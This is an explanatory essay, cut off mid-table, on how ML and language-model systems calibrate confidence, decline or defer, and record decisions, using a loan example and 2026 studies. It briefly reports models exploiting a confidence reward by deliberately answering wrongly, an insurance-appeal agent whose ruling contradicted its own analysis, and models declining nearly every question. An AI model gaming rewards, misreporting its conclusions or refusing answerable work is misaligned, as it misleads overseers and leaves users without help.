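In an experiment in the *Nature* version, four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, each answered the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA twice. Each model then compared its two answers and declined to answer if they were inconsistent. Every model gave fewer wrong answers with this check, but the check also reduced the number of right ones. A developer who ranked models with and without the check by accuracy would therefore reject the safer option, although a test that stated a penalty for errors could reverse that ranking.

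The argument establishes the direction of the incentive but not how strongly developers respond to it. OpenAI itself released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini, which guesses far more, so developers evidently weigh things other than accuracy too.

In reinforcement learning the connection is more direct, because the score itself changes the model. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses models that give an answer and state their confidence in it. If the reward is one for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one, a model with a 40% chance of being right receives 0.4 on average whether it states 40% or 99%. Such a reward neither favours nor discourages overconfidence.

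One remedy is to subtract from the reward the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as one and a wrong answer as zero. A model that is right 40% of the time then earns 0.16 on average if it states 40% confidence, and loses 0.09 if it states 90%. Log loss would also favour accurate confidence, but it is risky as the only reward because a model could earn almost the maximum by deliberately answering wrongly and stating a confidence near zero. Tan and colleagues report that models do exploit badly designed rewards in this way on some questions. Pretraining can't be exploited like this because the text, not the model, determines the next token.

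### How post-training changes confidence

Studies often find overconfidence after post-training, and *DiCal* (2026) cites four earlier examples. In one of the largest recent comparisons, *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), Huang, Li and colleagues put 22,267 factual questions to five pretrained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and to the post-trained version of each. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the answer, not by anything the model stated in words.

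The pretrained models gave between 38 and 104 wrong answers at a confidence of 95% or more. Their post-trained versions gave between 560 and 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many for each pair. Right answers at that confidence also became more common, but by a much smaller factor. For Mistral-7B, about 96% of the answers at that confidence were right before post-training and about 75% afterwards.

Part of the increase came from the chat format normally used with post-trained models. Without that format, the post-trained models tested still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their pretrained versions.

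Huang and colleagues also followed one model, Llama-3.1-8B, through the published stages of a post-training process called TÜLU 3. The number of confident errors rose at every stage:

| Stage | Wrong answers at 95% confidence or more |
|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 63 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 258 |
| After preference optimisation | 621 |
| After reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers | 852 |

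The first increase is harder to attribute to rewards alone, because supervised fine-tuning is also likelihood training. The loss function stayed the same and only the examples changed. This is consistent with the premise that the training data lacked examples of declining to answer, though the study did not test whether adding them would have prevented the increase.

For preference optimisation, Huang and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. The method they analyse, direct preference optimisation, has the loss

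−ln σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

Here m is a scaled measure of how far training has shifted probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one. The loss is 0.31 when m is 1, 0.05 when m is 3 and 0.007 when m is 5, but it never reaches zero. Increasing m therefore always lowers the loss a little more, even if the model has no information about which answer is true.

The researchers tested this by capping the gap m, with a lower cap when the original model was less certain. The cap reduced confident errors by up to 35% over repeated passes through the same preference data, but by only 2.4% after a single pass. Unlimited growth of the gap seems to matter mainly during long training, so it probably explains only part of the increase in the table.

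The direction of these results is more reliable than the exact figures, which are inconsistent within the paper. The post-trained Mistral-7B has 1,366 confident errors in one table and 1,630 in another. One table shows post-training lowering that model's accuracy from 52% to 42%, but a breakdown of the same questions shows accuracy rising on both tests they came from. The models are also small by current standards.

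In the example of the bridge with three possible opening dates, a user could discover the model's uncertainty by asking several times and getting different answers. Huang and colleagues tried this with the confident errors of post-trained models, drawing ten new answers to each question. In 68% of cases, the models kept giving the same false name. Once training has concentrated the probability on one wrong answer, displaying the alternatives or asking again reveals much less.

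However, post-training affects confidence in more than one way. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mixture of mathematics problems. The first learned from correct solutions written by a larger model. The second used reinforcement learning with a reward for correct final answers. The third used on-policy distillation, in which the small model wrote its own solutions and the larger model supplied a target for every token.

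The researchers then measured how useful the token probabilities were before and after the model reasoned. For the probabilities before reasoning, they checked whether confidence was higher on problems the model went on to solve than on those it did not, where a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. For the probabilities after reasoning, they compared a simple majority vote over many solutions with a vote among only the most confident tenth.

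| Version | Score before reasoning | Accuracy, majority vote | Accuracy, most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.59 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.53 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.32 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.64 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Reinforcement learning made the model's initial confidence misleading, because it tended to be higher on problems the model would fail. Yet its confidence over a complete solution was the most useful of the four. The version trained by distillation showed the reverse pattern, and towards the end of its reasoning its confidence was higher for wrong solutions than for right ones. A bank that used such a score to send difficult cases to a person would need to know when in the process the software measured it.

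These scores measure whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, not whether it is well calibrated. The study covers one small model and one subject, and its starting model had already been post-trained, so it qualifies Huang and colleagues' finding without contradicting it. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites research in which training on human feedback also changed the confidence that models state in words, even when performance on the task improved.

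### Where a model commits to an answer

A model that answers an unanswerable question may still contain information that it should have declined. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined ten post-trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the analysis concerned questions with a known answer, and half concerned questions without one, for example because a necessary document was missing. For each question they compared two of the scores that the model computes for the first token of its reply:

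Δ = highest score of a token that begins an answer − highest score of a token that begins an abstention

A positive Δ means the model leans towards answering. In one example, Δ was 3.25, so the leading answer token was about 26 times as probable as the leading abstention token. The sign of Δ correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

Δ was generally lower for unanswerable questions, so the models distinguished them to some extent, but it was still zero or higher on 27% of them. To find the parts responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each attention head and feed-forward block, the components that make up a model's layers. They trained the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then applied pressure to open or close all of them. They counted a component as part of the decision if its gate resisted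 that pressure. In a typical model, about 5% of the components met this criterion.

Components that favoured answering tended to lie in earlier layers, and those that favoured abstaining in later ones. By the time the later components acted, the lean towards answering was often too strong for them to reverse. When the researchers amplified the abstention components up to threefold, the models leaned towards answering 20% of unanswerable questions, down from 30%, but they also leaned towards declining 42% of answerable ones, up from 32%.

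In those starting figures, needless abstention was about as common as unsupported answering, which does not fit a model that simply guesses too much. A small additional network that read the components separately reduced both errors, cutting needless abstention to 13%, and raised decision accuracy by 12 points. The components apparently hold information that the model loses when it adds their outputs together.

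Removing the components that favoured answering made the models answer more often, not less, so the division between components that favour answering and those that favour abstention is not clean. Nguyen and colleagues infer that the components that favoured answering also help distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Because all ten models had been through post-training, the study cannot show whether pretraining or later rewards produced the pattern.

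Nguyen and colleagues did not study ordinary factual mistakes, so their results may not extend to them. When Huang and colleagues traced the scores through the layers of Mistral-7B, confident right answers and confident wrong ones looked much the same. In both, one candidate pulled clearly ahead only in roughly the last 15% of the layers. For more than a third of the confident errors, the right answer was not among the model's top fifty candidates. A model may therefore have a usable internal signal that a question has no answer, but no comparable signal that its own answer is false.

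### Whether confident errors are inevitable

A system that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. OpenAI gives a more useful example, a program that answers using a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and declines everything else. Neither contradicts the bound, because both have a large δ. The first puts all its probability on a sentence that makes up a tiny share of real text. Under the theorem, a pretrained model therefore cannot both match the distribution of its training text and avoid errors on unseen facts.

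Users need a model's stated confidence to match how often it is right, which is a different kind of calibration from matching the distribution of text. A model that answers the birthdays it has seen, declines the others and is right 80% of the time when it states 80% would be well calibrated for its users, though it would no longer imitate its training text. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a good post-trained model to be poorly calibrated in their sense, which is based on the distribution of text. Declining also doesn't require a more capable model. OpenAI points out that a small model with no knowledge of Māori can easily decline a question in that language, while a model with a little knowledge has to estimate whether that is enough to answer.

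Retrieval and tools change which facts an agent lacks. If it can look up the bridge's date in an archive, it no longer matters how often that date appeared in the training data. OpenAI accepts that search reduces hallucinations, but notes that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing. In the loan example, a credit register would probably not contain last month's pay. Asking the applicant for a new photograph would solve the problem, if the developers had given the agent a way and a reason to ask.

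Users may prefer confident answers, in which case developers are giving them what they want. The evidence for this is indirect. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes research in which reward models, the programs that predict human rankings during post-training, often favoured confident responses whether or not they were correct. Huang and colleagues likewise attribute part of the effect to people who reward assertive answers. But someone comparing two answers may not know which is right, so their choice is weak evidence of what they would want after relying on a false one. Errors also differ in how much harm they can do. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented meaning for an acronym with a false statement about how much weight a lift can carry. If people prefer confidence, this strengthens the premise about post-training rewards and weakens the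 case for blaming likelihood training.

### Classifiers on unfamiliar inputs

A classifier can be highly confident about an input unlike anything in its training data, even without post-training. Training computes the log loss only on the available examples, so it does little to constrain the probabilities for other inputs. A classifier with a fixed list of categories must also divide 100% of its probability among them, so one trained only on cats and dogs must split it between "cat" and "dog" even when given a photograph of a payslip.

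Many models extend a learned trend indefinitely, which often produces high confidence. For example, a simple scoring model might calculate the log-odds of repayment as the applicant's monthly income minus €1,000, divided by €1,000. An income of €2,600 gives log-odds of 1.6, or an 83% probability of repayment. If a typing error turns the figure into €26,000, the log-odds become 25, and the probability differs from 100% by less than a billionth. The training data may not have included any such income, but the formula gives a probability closer to 0% or 100% the further the income is from €1,000, where the probability is 50%.

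Good calibration on familiar data therefore offers limited protection. *CALIBER* (2026) makes the same point about new tasks and subjects. Its method trains language models to state their confidence before and after reasoning. This improved calibration on two tests outside the mathematical training data, but confidence and accuracy still did not fully match.

Banks can reduce the risk by checking whether an application resembles the training data before they use the score. That check would flag the €26,000 but not the €2,800 average that replaced the missing payslip, because an average is typical of the training data.

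## When a system should abstain or defer, and whether it does

When a bank flags a doubtful application, its system can give its best answer anyway, give no answer, or pass the case to a loan officer. The right choice depends on how likely the answer is to be correct and how serious a mistake would be.

### Declining, deferring, refusing and hedging

In the loan example, the agent abstains if it writes "illegible" for the blurred month and defers if it sends the application to an officer. Abstention alone may not help, because if the next program averages the two readable payslips, it gets €2,600 and the bank still approves the loan.

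*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "epistemic abstention" for withholding an answer because the support for it is too weak. Refusal on policy grounds is different, because a chatbot that won't explain how to build a weapon may be able to answer correctly. Counting the two together overstates a model's ability to detect when its answers are poorly supported.

Hedged wording is also different from abstention. "The income appears to be about €2,600" is still an answer, and a program that copies the figure into the loan file will drop the word "appears". The two are hard to separate when researchers count abstentions. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that, for one model, a language model acting as grader classed 20% of the replies as abstentions, while a program that looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence found only 1%.

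### The threshold rule

Suppose a right answer earns one point, declining earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs L points. A system whose answer has probability p of being right can expect to score

p − (1 − p) × L

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores 0. If the system's chance of being right is p, answering has an expected score of p − L(1 − p). This is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L), so the system should answer only above that threshold. If the threshold is t, then L equals t/(1 − t). Moon traces this rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a recognition system should reject an input.

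At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. A guess with a 40% chance of being right scores 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 on average, so declining is better. An answer with an 80% chance scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, so it is worth giving. Under right-or-wrong grading, L and t are both zero, so any guess is worth making.

In the loan example, the model gave "2,600" a probability of 40%. Even if that probability was accurate, writing the figure would be worthwhile only if an incorrect income cost the bank less than two-thirds of what a correct one was worth.

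The claim that likelihood training leads to confident answers "where abstention was called for" therefore has no fixed meaning until someone sets the confidence threshold t. A 60% chance of being right is good enough for a pub quiz answer but not for a drug dose.

The rule also depends on the true chance of being right, which may differ from the confidence a system states. Without measurements, Rodrigues and colleagues' design agents stated 97% confidence, but only 64% of their parts were correct. At t = 0.75, their stated confidence would justify answering every time, which would score −0.44 on average.

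### Coverage and error

Raising the confidence threshold for answering reduces both coverage and errors. In an invented example, a system faces 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on each of 40 questions, a 70% chance on each of 30, and a 30% chance on each of the other 30.

| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Errors among answers | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 3 |
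|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 68 | 32 | 32% | 36 | −28 |
| The 70 most certain | 59 | 11 | 16% | 48 | 26 |
| The 40 most certain | 38 | 2 | 5% | 36 | 32 |

Declining the 30 least certain questions avoids 21 errors and gives up 9 right answers. Declining the next 30 avoids only 9 errors and gives up 21 right answers, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does much more harm than a right answer does good.

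All of this assumes the system can tell the three groups apart. If it declined 30 questions at random, it would still be wrong on about 32% of the rest. Zong and colleagues measured how well a model chooses which questions to decline by letting it answer or decline each one, then requiring a best guess on those it had declined. They used PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure facts.

With no special instructions, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions, and 53% of its answers were wrong. When the researchers told it to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered 29%, and 22% of those answers were wrong. With that instruction, the model gave about 23 right answers and 6 wrong ones per 100 questions. Its forced guesses showed that it had also withheld about 26 answers that would have been right.

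A more selective method asked the model for its confidence and kept only the most confident 56% of its answers. This kept 82% of the right answers, although 32% of the answers it kept were wrong. Zong and colleagues' own method also asks for confidence, tells the model what right answers, wrong answers and abstentions are worth, and gives it principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. It did slightly worse than simple confidence ranking on GPT-5 mini, but averaged over three models, it scored 28.7% higher than the best alternative on a measure of how well abstentions separate wrong answers from right ones.

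Models can also abstain selectively without being told to. When Kalai and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini the SimpleQA questions without mentioning abstention, it was right on 16%, wrong on 21% and gave no answer to 63%. When the instructions ruled out abstaining, it was right on 22% and wrong on 77%. Answering almost everything added about 6 right answers and 56 wrong ones per 100 questions, so the model had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong.

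### Why deferral depends on the receiver

An abstaining system only has to compare its answer with no answer. A deferring system also has to consider who will receive the case. Let h be the receiver's chance of deciding the case correctly, and c the cost of handing it over, in the same points as before. If the receiver has to give an answer, deferring beats answering when

p < h − c × (1 − t)

Suppose t is 0.75, a handover deducts 0.2 points, and a loan officer would be right 90% of the time. The system should then defer any case where its own chance of being right is below 85%. An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.2 on average, which is better than abstaining, but deferring to the officer scores 0.4 after the deduction. If the officer is right only 60% of the time, deferring scores −0.8, and abstaining would be better.

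The value of h must refer to the cases that the system defers, which are probably harder than average. An officer who reads almost every ordinary payslip correctly may do no better than the agent on a blurred one. Asking the applicant for a new photograph is more useful than getting a second opinion on the blurred one, because it provides information that neither the officer nor the agent had.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

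A model can't apply the threshold rule if it doesn't know the penalty for errors. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in the question, and they tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Under their rule, a model gets one point for a right answer, none for a wrong one and t points for abstaining. Its best choices are the same as they would be if abstaining scored zero and a wrong answer lost t/(1 − t) points. They used thresholds (t) of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points.

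All four models abstained more as the threshold rose. Stating the rule also raised their scores when the penalty for an error was one point, from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4 and from 0.43 to 0.46 for Gemini 3 Pro. At penalties of three and nine, however, all four scored below zero, which is the score a program would get by always replying "I don't know". A negative score at a penalty of three means that a model got fewer than 75% of the questions it answered right, so the models still answered too often.

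Stating the rule also removed the conflict between accuracy and declining to answer. Under ordinary grading, every model's accuracy had fallen when it compared two of its answers and declined if they disagreed. With the rule stated, the same check improved every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, where declining never improves the score, the models used the comparison to choose the better of their two answers.

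Moon examined whether a rise in abstention shows that a model is applying the threshold. The main experiment used 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters). Each received the rule from Kalai and colleagues, either alone or with the added line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

The models responded to the mention of abstention as a possible reply, and hardly at all to the threshold t. At t = 0.75, the line mentioning abstention raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered the rate by 5.5 points, although the rule requires more abstention at higher thresholds. Even when the prompt stated no rule, the line raised abstention from 4% to 54%.

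Moon also tested eight other open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In four of them, the added line produced abstention rates of only 38% to 66%. Raising the threshold increased these rates by 3.4 points at most, even though they had much more room to rise than a rate above 90%.

The individual decisions were also inconsistent. A system that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 should also decline it at 0.9, but without the added line the models reversed themselves in this way on 13.5% of questions on average, and one did so on 40%. Moon acknowledges that some reversals could be noise, or that stating a higher threshold might change a model's estimate of its chance of being right.

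To test whether the models lacked a usable estimate of their own accuracy, Moon gave them one. The prompt showed a model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, repeated the rule and asked whether to give the answer. On a scale where 1 means perfect compliance and 0 means that the threshold had no effect, the small models averaged 0.037. Two models with 14 billion parameters scored much higher, at 0.46 and 0.31, but when they had to judge their own answers, the threshold still made little difference to how often they declined.

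A developer can instead apply the threshold outside the model. In Moon's version, a program asks the model in a separate chat whether its answer is correct. The program then uses earlier answers whose correctness is known to convert the model's reply into a probability, and compares that probability with t.

| Threshold | Share answered, external threshold | Answers right | Share answered, added line | Answers right |
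|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% | 71% | 7% | 82% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 82% | 9% | 84% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 89% | 8% | 81% |

With the external threshold, coverage falls as the stakes rise, but the answers are worth having only if the conversion is good. When Moon fitted the conversion to one set of trivia questions and applied it to the more obscure PopQA questions, the system answered 29% of them at t = 0.75 and scored worse than always declining. A bank that calibrated its threshold on past customers could have the same problem with a new group of applicants.

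Training a model to follow the threshold only partly worked. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, although it should answer more at a lower threshold. Training on four thresholds fixed the ordering. But in both versions, adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words." made the model answer about 93% of questions at a threshold of 0.75, up from 1% in the version trained on two thresholds. If someone at a bank added a similar line to keep summaries short, the agent could stop declining without any change to the model.

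Moon's results come from small models and short factual questions, and the four larger models in the earlier test did respond to the threshold. But Moon's results show that a high abstention rate is poor evidence that a model adjusts for the stakes.

### Whether confidence drives abstention

Even a model that sets its threshold badly may use confidence to choose which questions to decline. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and models from DeepSeek and Qwen. They converted 1,000 SimpleQA questions to multiple choice with four options. They first measured each model's confidence when it had to choose an answer, then asked the same questions with abstention as a fifth option.

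Low confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second. Its effect was about ten times that of alternatives such as the question's topic or how easily a search could find relevant information. The researchers also tested for cause and effect by changing the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They took the average difference in activity between questions where the model strongly preferred answering to abstaining and questions where it preferred answering only slightly. Adding this difference while the model worked on other questions made it abstain less often, and subtracting it made it abstain more often.

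This result is compatible with Moon's, because choosing which questions to decline is separate from deciding how many to decline. In a further phase, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a stated threshold. As Moon reports, larger models abstained more as the threshold rose, but GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even when the threshold was 10%. If one of four options must be right, the most likely one has at least a 25% chance of being correct, so a model following the instruction would have answered every question.

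The models are now old, and the finding doesn't extend to every model of their generation. The researchers left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of second-round questions.

### How often current models decline

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that penalises wrong answers. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, where the researchers work, runs the test on new models. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that when the test came out, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

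Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version introduced in October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy. It reports three measures:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly.
- The net score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. It runs from −100 to 100, and zero means as many wrong answers as right ones.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, which also includes partial answers and questions the model did not attempt.

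Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model answered about 12% of questions wrongly and declined or partly answered about 9%. Its hallucination rate, meaning the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, would then be about 57%.

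The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model failed to get right, so it is easy to misread. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, both 4%, at particular settings. The next lowest, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model judging by its name. A model that can answer few questions correctly can still do well on this measure by declining often, and one that always declined would score 0%.

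Subtracting wrong answers from right ones penalises each error by one point, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. With the same answers, Claude Fable 5.2 would score well above zero if the penalty were three points, but about −29 if it were nine. This is clearly better than the four models that Kalai and colleagues tested, even allowing for the different questions. But an organisation for which one error outweighs nine right answers would be better off with a system that declined every question, unless the model became more cautious when told the stakes.

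Questions about invented subjects test abstention more directly, because declining is the only right response. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* (2026) reports a test of 57 models on 200 made-up species names, with a prompt that allowed "NA" for unknown species. The models gave an answer in 33.6% of cases, ranging from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. The full GPT-5 answered in 2.5% of cases, slightly more often than GPT-5 nano, its smallest version. Because the option to decline was enough for some models and nearly useless for others, a developer has to test the particular model in use.

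### Systems designed to decline

A developer can make deferral one of a language model's permitted outputs, instead of relying on it to express uncertainty unprompted. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) describes a classifier that returns YES, NO or TBD ("to be decided"). Its training examples include cases labelled TBD, so it can learn to recognise insufficient evidence. The operator then sets a minimum probability for each output, and any case that reaches none of them also becomes TBD. The operator can make the system more cautious by raising those minimums, without retraining it.

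The classifier agreed with the labels on 82.6% of 44,597 test cases, and did worst on TBD. Chandrasekaran, who works for a company in this field, did not estimate how harmful the different errors would be in any real application.

Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, simulated a credit pipeline for seven Latin American jurisdictions with 23,000 synthetic cases. Each case needed evidence from several outside providers, some of which did not respond. In 3,582 cases (15.6%), the right outcome was to escalate because a provider needed for the compliance decision had not responded.

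A pipeline that took no account of missing responses decided 55.1% of these cases anyway. Akhtyamov calls these decisions silent, though some may have been right by luck. Adding a layer that reviewed the first result and tried to repair errors reduced the share to 6.5%. It also cut needless compliance flags from 22.5% to 5.0% and missed flags from 15.3% to 3.5%, so the pipeline did not improve merely by flagging less.

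However, the simulation assumed that the repair layer would detect each error with probability 0.85 and correct a detected error with probability 0.92, which repairs 78% of errors. Needless and missed flags fell by almost exactly that proportion. Silent decisions fell further. A 78% reduction would have left about 12%, so some other part of the simulation must account for the rest of the drop. The simulation used no language model. The results show that missing evidence is a likely source of silent failures in such a pipeline, but they do not show how many of those failures a real reviewing system would stop.

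Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, used live language models to rule on appeals against health insurers that had refused to authorise treatment. The system divides the work into steps such as retrieving evidence, checking it against rules and challenging the provisional ruling. A final step either lets the ruling proceed, with some spot checks, or holds it until a person has reviewed it.

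Seck tested this system and two standard ways of prompting an agent on 11 cases. The new system made no silent errors, meaning wrong rulings that took effect without a request for review, while the other two made five and six. In one case, an agent correctly concluded in a long analysis that the patient did not meet the criteria, then ruled in the patient's favour anyway. A person who read only the ruling would have had no reason to doubt it.

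The reported counts don't quite match the results table, which marks six and seven errors for the two agents and shows nine correct rulings for Seck's system, not ten. The comparison is also uneven, because the other agents had no review stage. Seck's system made two errors and sent both to review, but it sent six of the 11 cases to mandatory review and put a seventh on hold. Seven cases chosen at random would have included both errors 38% of the time. The test shows that such a design can work, but it is too small to show that the system can detect its own errors.

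### Whether reviewers catch the errors

Both systems depend on what happens after a case reaches a person. Akhtyamov counts an undecidable case as handled correctly once the pipeline escalates it. Seck argues that a reviewer who saw the system's warnings would look closely at the doubtful part of a ruling. That is plausible, but neither study gave its cases to real reviewers.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it enough. It matters most when the reviewer sees the system's proposed answer before forming a view. Suppose a bank sends an officer 100 doubtful applications, the system's suggestion is wrong for 40 of them, and the officer would decide 90% correctly without it. The officer makes 10 errors by ignoring the suggestions, about 25 by accepting half of them without checking, and 40 by accepting them all. Each of those 40 errors also has a person's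 approval, so anyone who reads the file later has less reason to question it.

People can catch failures that software misses, as they did with Wu's assistant. But Wu built that assistant and knew what its reports should look like, whereas a loan officer with a long queue may have only a few minutes for each file. A second language model won't necessarily catch the failures either, since the reviewing models in the software-repair study by Bai and colleagues often approved insecure code.

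Seck distinguishes a person who can override a decision from one who must approve it before it takes effect. Required approval prevents a decision from taking effect unseen, but it cannot make the reviewer look carefully. A bank could measure how carefully its officers check by adding applications with known errors to the review queue. It could also ask officers to record the applicant's income themselves before they see the agent's figure. Without measuring how carefully officers check, the bank would have little reason to assume that deferring to them makes its decisions safer.

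### The cost of declining too often

A system can decline so often that it becomes useless. When Zong and colleagues told the small model Llama 3 8B to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered only 0.2% of the questions, and so gave hardly any wrong answers.

Moon compared the results with a perfect selector, which would answer exactly the questions a model would get right. At a threshold of 0.5, the line that named abstention achieved about a tenth of the perfect selector's gain over always declining, and the external threshold achieved about two-fifths. In one case, the final version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of 500 questions, although it would have been right on 32% of them. Declining was reasonable if the model could not distinguish those questions from the rest, since 32% is below the threshold. The loss came from the model's poor ability to predict which questions it would get right,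 and changing the threshold would not have fixed it.

So far, the threshold rule has assumed that declining costs nothing. If it costs d points, the system should answer when

p > t − d × (1 − t)

With t at 0.75 and a penalty of 0.4 for declining, the threshold for answering drops to 0.65. If declining is as harmful as a wrong answer, the threshold drops to zero and the system should always give its best guess. Zong and colleagues describe an injured person who asks a friend how long they have to file a legal claim. A friend who has just filed a similar claim in the same court might reasonably answer, especially if the deadline is close and the person can't afford a lawyer.

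Chandrasekaran argues that needless deferral usually does less harm than an unsupported action, because it only triggers a review. That seems right for a loan decision that can wait until tomorrow, but less so for a patient whose treatment is on hold. A driverless car can't leave a decision open, since braking and continuing are both actions. Reviewers also have limited time. If a system defers so many cases that they have to rush, h falls, and deferring the cases that most need attention helps less.

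A wrong decision can also affect one party more than another. For a bank, a wrong approval might cost about as much as a right one earns, so an approval would need at least a 50% chance of being right. For an applicant, a loan they can't repay might do nine times as much harm as a right approval does good, which raises the threshold to 90%. An approval with a 70% chance of being right would meet the bank's threshold but not the applicant's, and the bank sets the threshold that is used.

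## What a decision record contains and how silent failure affects it

If the applicant falls behind on her repayments, the bank will want to know how a wrong income got into her file. How much it can find out depends on what it stored when it made the decision.

### The fields of a record

To reconstruct a decision, an investigator needs about nine kinds of information. For the three systems in the loan example, a full record would contain the following:

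| Field | Rule engine | Scoring model | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs as received | Two payslip figures of €2,600 and a gap | The application with the latest income missing, and the €2,800 that replaced it | Photographs of the three payslips |
| Retrieved material | None | The average income of past applicants | The credit register's reply |
| System version and settings | Version of the rule program | Versions of the model and the data-preparation software | Model version, temperature and other sampling settings |
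| Instructions and rules in force | Average of at least €2,500 over three payslips | Cut-off of 8% | The prompt and the bank's policy |
| Output | Error code for missing income | Default probability of 6%, shown as an approval | €2,600 for the blurred month, the summary and the recommendation |
| Confidence | None | 94% that she will repay | 40% for "2,600" |
| Alternatives | None | Refusal, at 8% or more | Other amounts (50% together) and "illegible" (10%) |
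| Human action | The clerk asks for a better copy | The officer approves | The officer approves, after opening certain documents |
| Time | When the program halted and the clerk wrote | When the model scored and the officer approved | When each model call, tool call and approval took place |

Most of these entries are routine, but a few would show what went wrong. For the scoring model, the most important entry is the input before any preparation. If the record begins after the software has filled in the missing income, it contains an ordinary figure of €2,800 and nothing looks wrong. For the agent, the photograph shows that the third payslip was unreadable, and the 40% shows that the model was guessing. The prompt and the policy show which rules were in force, but recording which rule determined the outcome is harder.

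Solozobov points out that many logging systems store enough to replay a decision but not enough to judge it. Anyone with the same model and the same €2,800 figure can reproduce the 6%. To judge the approval, they would also need to know whether €2,800 was the right figure and whether the officer had a real chance to object.

### Traceability, transparency and monitoring

Traceability concerns individual decisions, so it differs from transparency, which means that outsiders can see how a system works. A bank could publish its model and lending policy and still be unable to say which income figure it used for a particular applicant. It could also keep a complete record of its decision about her without disclosing it.

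Monitoring tracks trends in a running system. Suppose 10% of applications start arriving without a recent income, and the software fills each gap with the average. The variance of the incomes, a measure of their spread, then falls by roughly 10%. A monitor might detect that change, but the bank would need individual records to identify whose income was missing. If the gaps had been there since the system's first day, the monitor would have no drop in variance to detect.

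General documentation describes a system as a whole. A common form is the model card, which summarizes what a model can do and where it tends to fail. Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) note in *SAFESHIELD* that model cards do not capture what happened in an individual interaction. A card might warn that a model reads blurred text badly, but the investigator would still not know what the model did with this payslip.

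Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that records should cover the people around a model as well as the model. Their approach, reviewability, divides a decision process into technical and organisational parts and is used to identify the records needed at each stage. The stages run from commissioning the system, through training and testing, to individual decisions, their effects and any later investigation. The idea comes from English administrative law, under which courts can examine how a public body reached a decision.

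Organisational records would be the most useful for investigating the €2,800 figure. An investigator would want to know who chose to fill gaps with averages, whether anyone tested this on applicants whose income had just fallen, and why the officer's screen did not mark the figure as an estimate. A mathematical explanation of how the model got from €2,800 to 6% would not include this information.

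Cobbe and colleagues use the term "unwitting opacity" for cases where people do not think to record such things, perhaps because they do not realise anyone will need them. This can happen whether or not a failure is silent. The developer who chose the averages may have left the choice unrecorded because it seemed minor.

### What each type of system can record

Solozobov compared four types of system by how much of a decision record each one supplies. The comparison uses six groups of information, rated as follows:

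| Information | Rule engine | Learned model with rules | Learned model with human review | AI agents |
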